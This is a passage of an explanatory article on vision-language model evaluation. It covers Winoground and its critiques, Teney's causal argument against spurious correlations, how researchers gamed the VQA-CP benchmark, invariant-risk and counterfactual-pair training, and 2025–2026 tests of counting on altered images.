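*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which came out a month before the tutorial, tests whether a model is sensitive to how words combine. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model can't match these captions to the right images just by recognizing mugs and grass, since both appear in both images.

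The model gives a match score to each of the four combinations of image and caption. It passes on text if the right caption scores higher than the wrong one for both images, and on image if the right image scores higher than the wrong one for both captions. To pass on the group score it must do both, so each correct pairing has to score higher than each incorrect one. Four of the 24 possible orders of the scores meet this condition, so random scores would pass one time in six.

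| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL, the best model on group score | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| ViLBERT | 23.8 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

None of the models beat random scoring on the group measure. A model can do worse than random if it prefers the same picture whatever the caption, because it then fails every time. Thrush and colleagues found that most models scored zero on items whose two photographs came from the same series and looked very similar.

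In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), Diwan, Berry and colleagues questioned what these scores measured. They went through all 400 items and judged that only 171 directly tested the ability to combine words. Others depended on tiny or blurred details, awkward wording or outside knowledge. One required knowing that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not. In some, a caption fits both pictures but describes one better.

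They also criticized the comparison with people. The human judges saw one image and one caption and answered yes or no. Their score for the pair was the proportion who said yes. A model had to give a graded score on its own. On the ambiguous items, even a perfect judge who answered this way could get zero.

The scoring also hid real differences between models. When Diwan and colleagues had each model search all 800 images for a caption's match, CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten 81% of the time, UNITER 55% and LXMERT 27%. On Winoground's own measures, neither CLIP nor UNITER had clearly beaten the other. Diwan and colleagues still did not dismiss the Winoground result, because the models also struggled with the 171 straightforward items. They thought the models had more trouble combining image and text than understanding the sentence.

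Generative models also proved awkward to evaluate on Winoground, as *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) noted, because the benchmark needs a match score and these models write text. Researchers have still used it for larger models, as in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023). Those scores depend partly on how the researchers turn the model's text into a choice, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures.

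### The same concern with current models

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google similarly argued in *Humanity's First Exam* that today's benchmarks measure the best a model can do and obscure how often it fails at easy things. Their 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model sees several coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

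The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. The best reached 92.4%, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, noted that it came from one of Google's rivals. Part of the drop would occur even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time.

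Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions around one that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the results don't measure how often models fail on easy tasks in ordinary use. The main weakness was visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

This is a different kind of failure from the ones in the tutorial. The models of 2022 mostly could not solve Winoground's questions, while the top five models in 2026 solved every group of questions at least some of the time, but not consistently.

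Other tests still show things that models cannot do at all. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions about basic visual perception, such as following an object or judging how things are arranged in space. Eight models tried each question three times, and on 16% of the questions every attempt failed. That figure excludes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was tested later and also had weaknesses, such as perceiving color less well than Qwen 3.8 Max.

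## Why did it say that more data would not be enough, and what did it propose?

In Part 3, Teney traced the failures on unfamiliar data to the spurious correlations that ordinary training rewards. In VQA data, for instance, the answer to "What sport…?" is usually "tennis", and about 80% of the answers to questions beginning "Is" or "Are" are "yes". Teney showed a model that correctly answered "green" when asked which color was lit on a traffic light. Editing the picture and seeing if the answer changes would test whether the model had used the light to answer.

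Teney argued that collecting more examples would not be enough, because passively collected data fits several causal explanations. If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something hidden may cause both. With a larger sample, we can measure the correlation more precisely, but we still can't tell which explanation is right.

### The red car

Teney's main example was a model that predicts from a photograph whether a car can exceed 200 km/h. Red cars are often fast, but only because the brand and model of a car influence both its color and its speed. With invented numbers for 1,000 cars, it works like this:

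| | Cars | Red | Red and fast | Other colors and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports cars | 200 | 160 | 144 | 36 |
| Family cars | 800 | 40 | 2 | 38 |

Among the 200 red cars, 146 are fast:

P(fast | red) = 146/200 = 0.73

Now suppose someone repaints every car red. This is an intervention, written do(red), and it leaves the engines alone, so the same 220 cars are fast as before:

P(fast | do(red)) = 220/1,000 = 0.22

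A dataset that records only color and speed gives the first number, 0.73. The dataset would look the same if red paint made cars faster, and in that case the repainting would raise the share of fast cars to 0.73. Recording ten million cars of the same mix would still give 0.73.

Teney said the extra information needed to get 0.22 could come from human knowledge about the task or from data collected under different conditions, such as before and after a repainting. Knowledge alone can be enough, because someone who knows that the type of car is the only thing that affects both color and speed can calculate 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 from the table.

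However, a model that only has to predict speed may not need the causal explanation. If the photographs show the badge as well as the paint, the 40 red family cars are informative, because only two of them are fast. With enough exceptions like these, ordinary training can teach a model to rely on the badge. The argument against more data is strongest where exceptions are missing, or so rare that ignoring them adds almost nothing to the model's error.

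### Three levels of question

Teney used a hierarchy from *The Book of Why* (2018), by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, to work out what a test can reveal. He matched each level to a kind of benchmark.

| Level | Medical example | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Are young patients in better health? | In-distribution test |
| Intervening | Do patients recover better after taking the medicine? | Out-of-distribution test, such as a different dataset |
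| Imagining the alternative | This patient did not take the medicine and is ill. Would he be better if he had? | Pairs of nearly identical examples with different answers |

For the third level, a tester might show a model a photograph of three giraffes, then the same photograph with one giraffe edited out, and check that the model's count drops to two. Teney also suggested a harder version, in which the model is given a picture of a green traffic light and must produce the picture for which the answer would be "red".

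Each level needs strictly more causal information than the one before, so on this account a model can't learn to answer the second and third kinds of question from passive data alone. Good tests are also hard to design, because the designer needs information that the model lacks about what should change the answer. The levels match the tests only approximately, because a model can pass an out-of-distribution test by using a different shortcut that happens to work on it, as researchers found with VQA-CP.

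### VQA-CP and how researchers gamed it

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the existing VQA data so that answer priors would mislead. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. "Tennis" became the most common answer to "What sport…?" in the training set, and "skiing" in the test set. They called the new dataset VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Both sets had the same kind of images, and nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training, so a model that used the images should have been able to answer the test questions.

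The models of the time did not. Pretrained ones started from higher scores, but when Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues tested them in 2022, they lost almost as much:

| Model | VQAv2 | VQA-CP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 52.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Compact bilinear pooling | 59.7 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| ViLBERT | 67.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
| ALBEF, generative, no pretraining on images and text | 61.4 | 36.6 | 24.8 |
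| ALBEF, generative, pretrained on 14 million images | 72.1 | 49.6 | 22.5 |

The drop ranged from 21.8 to 25.6 points across all the pretrained versions. Pretraining raised ALBEF's score on VQA-CP by 13 points, but it raised the score on the ordinary test almost as much, so most of the gap remained. Increasing the pretraining data from 4 million to 14 million images added only 0.4 points on VQA-CP.

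CF-VQA, a method with no transformer and no pretraining, lost only 9.9 points. Its score apparently fell from 63.5% to 53.6%, though the published table has the two numbers reversed. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues took this as a sign that building in the right assumption helps more than scale. But CF-VQA's designers had built it to counter the exact bias that VQA-CP tests, and by then there was good reason to distrust that kind of success.

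Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) gave the reason in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. The re-splitting had made the answer priors in the test roughly the inverse of those in training. Suppose 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes". A program can invert this and guess "yes" at random only 10% of the time. If 10% of the test answers are "yes", it will be right 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time without seeing the image or reading past the first few words of the question.

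On the real test, this trick scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, while a standard trained model scored 43.0% and the best published method in the comparison scored 72.8%. It also beat all the published methods on questions about numbers. On the remaining questions, which have many possible answers, it scored 0.02%, so its overall accuracy was only 31.8%. Another trick was to block a trained model's top-ranked answer. That raised yes/no accuracy to 82.4%, but overall accuracy on questions from the training distribution fell from 64.7% to 30.9%.

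Teney, Kafle and colleagues found that most published methods relied on knowing how VQA-CP was built, and that many researchers had used the test set to choose between versions of their model. Researchers also usually checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQAv2, where the answers are more balanced, which hid the drop in performance. Teney and his colleagues recommended testing the same model on both kinds of data, without retraining it, and concentrating on questions that don't ask for a number or a yes or no. They also criticized Teney's own earlier work for using the question types from which VQA-CP was built.

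### Learning from several environments

That earlier work applied the first of the tutorial's two remedies, which is to divide the training data into "environments" where the spurious correlations differ but the causal ones stay the same. For example, if most sports cars are red in one town and yellow in another, a model trained separately on data from each town would learn different things about color but the same things about brands.

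Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this into a training objective. Let f be the part of the model that extracts features from the input, W the classifier that turns features into an answer, and R_e(W, f) the loss in environment e. The method looks for the f and W that

minimize R_1(W, f) + … + R_E(W, f),

on condition that, for this f, no other classifier would do better than W in any single environment.

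If the features include color but not brand, the best weight to put on redness differs between the towns, so no single classifier is best in both. To meet the condition, the model has to find features, such as the badge, that predict speed in the same way everywhere.

This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. In *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) used a simpler version. They gave each environment its own classifier W_e and penalized the classifiers for differing from each other:

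R_1(W_1, f) + … + R_E(W_E, f) + λ · variance of the W_e

A larger λ pushes the classifiers closer together. After training, the model uses their average.

For VQA-CP, they distributed the 65 question types among 15 environments. Overall accuracy rose from 37.9% to 42.4%. In a separate run, accuracy on the questions that are hardest to answer with shortcuts rose from 43.3% to 47.6%, while accuracy on in-distribution questions fell by 0.9 points. Dividing the data at random gave 43.5%, practically no gain, and grouping the questions automatically by their words gave 46.4%. So the improvement came from the choice of groups, which is the human knowledge that Teney said was necessary.

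The gains were smaller elsewhere. Treating VQAv2 and Visual Genome as two environments, instead of pooling them, raised accuracy from 63.3% to 63.8%. On GQA, Teney and colleagues made environments from rewordings of the same question. This helped when the training set was small but made no visible difference with the full set, which they said already covered the variety of wordings. The result suggests that a big enough dataset can sometimes replace the method, although this was not a test on unfamiliar data.

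Teney's slides also acknowledged that data from many different environments is hard to get, that the optimization is tricky, and that researchers can't use ordinary validation data to choose the most robust version of a model.

### Learning from near-identical pairs

The second remedy was to train on pairs of examples that differ in one important respect and have different labels. Annotators had made some of these pairs by slightly editing film reviews to turn praise into criticism. Programs can make others by painting an object out of a photograph and removing its label.

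One can simply add these examples to the training data. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argued that this wastes information, because the model never learns which examples belong together. Let x and x′ be the features of a pair, and d = x′ − x the difference between them. Let g be the gradient at x, meaning the direction in which a small change to x most increases the model's score for the label of x′. The extra loss is

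L_pair = 1 − (g · d) / (|g| |d|)

It is 0 if g and d point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Training therefore makes the model most sensitive to the change that altered the label.

The table gives accuracy for reviews and, for objects in photographs, mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the correct labels.

| Test | Ordinary training | Edited examples added | Edited examples and L_pair |
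|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original photographs | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Objects, edited photographs | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Film reviews, original | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Film reviews, edited | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Yelp reviews, without training on them | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 |

Most of the improvement on edited material came from the edited examples themselves, and the new loss added a point or two. This still fits Teney's argument, which was about the kind of data as well as how to train on it. When the researchers applied the loss to randomly matched examples instead of true pairs, the gain disappeared, and accuracy on film reviews fell to about chance.

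The results on VQA were less encouraging. The researchers made pairs by hiding the parts of the image that people had looked at to answer the question, but only about 7% of the training questions had records of where people looked. On the hard-to-game questions in VQA-CP, training on the pairs raised a basic model's accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, and adding the loss lowered it slightly to 44.7%. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, training on the edited examples alone lowered accuracy on a different dataset from 46.0% to 42.4%, and adding the loss raised it to 46.8%. Teney and colleagues noted that they had used simple language models and relatively little data, and left large models to future work.

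Teney accepted that models could sometimes rely on spurious cues. If conditions are guaranteed to stay the same, grass is a good clue that an animal is a cow, and it may be easier to learn than the animal's shape. A model that ignores such cues loses some accuracy in familiar conditions but is more reliable in new ones. He wanted developers to make that choice explicitly, especially in areas like medical imaging.

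### The objection from scale

CLIP's robustness is hard to reconcile with this argument. The model learned ordinary correlations from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, without using environments or edited pairs. For most models, accuracy on unfamiliar data rises predictably with accuracy on familiar data, but CLIP did better on unfamiliar data than this trend would predict. Teney listed the robustness of large vision-language models as an open question.

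The slides suggest a reply. CLIP's data was large and diverse, but people had also filtered, selected and weighted it. They cite a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*. Pictures from many places and photographers are a little like many environments mixed together, and selecting them adds human knowledge, so CLIP need not contradict the theory. The slides add that this kind of robustness tends to disappear during fine-tuning.

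But the reply makes the claim much less important in practice. Teney claimed that more of the same data would not help, but developers who collect from the whole web are getting more varied data. If variety is enough, they can build robust models without causal methods. The theory also becomes hard to test if one can explain any success or failure of scale by how diverse the data was.

A fairer test uses cases where even the whole web contains few exceptions. For example, almost no photographs show a dog with five legs.

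### Images altered to contradict expectations

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added legs to animals, stripes to the Adidas logo and rows to chessboards, then asked five leading models to count them. The models were right about all the unaltered images. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers gave the count for the normal version. Accuracy was 2.1% for animals with an extra leg.

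A simple classifier given the output of the models' vision encoders could count the legs with 95% accuracy, so the information was there but the full models failed to use it. Removing the background of the images raised the full models' average accuracy to 38%, presumably because the familiar subject was harder to recognize. This is the pattern that Teney described, and it appeared in models trained on vastly more data than ViLBERT or ALBEF.

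Later models have improved, but unevenly. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images and 15.1% on altered ones. On industrial images, though, it did better on the altered versions (85.1% against 72.6%). *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the normal count. Most of these runs had reasoning switched off, but turning it on for four of the models added only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images had been altered added 4.3 points.

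Scale seems to weaken models' reliance on expectations without removing it, though the findings are mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger models did worse in the two families they compared. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in every family but one, although their best model, with 31 billion parameters, still reached only 64.6%. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used scenes that are rare but possible, and concluded that scale does not solve the problem. Their figures are more favorable to scale than that conclusion. They measured how often a model kept the wrong answer it had given before seeing the image, and this fell from 63% for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model to 37% for the largest. GPT-5.5 was at 26%.

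Targeted training has also had partial success. Ma and colleagues raised a model's accuracy from 51.3% to 59.0% by fine-tuning it on written descriptions of rare situations, chosen to counter its strongest expectations. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training on simple drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs raised two models' accuracy on altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but helped little with other objects. This is what we would expect from Teney's "no free lunch", since each fix supplied knowledge about one kind of exception. But neither experiment shows that causal training works better than scaling up. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% on the rare scenes without the special fine-tuning, well above the smaller fine-tuned model.

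*FlowBench* (2026) included the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these tests did, but its task was different and involved imagining how movement would change a scene. On questions comparing the positions of objects, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89.5%. People scored 87.2% on a different selection of questions, and their mistakes were mostly to describe the scene as it was before the movement. The two models had no built-in geometry, and the researchers could not tell whether scale, data or something else explained the models' success.
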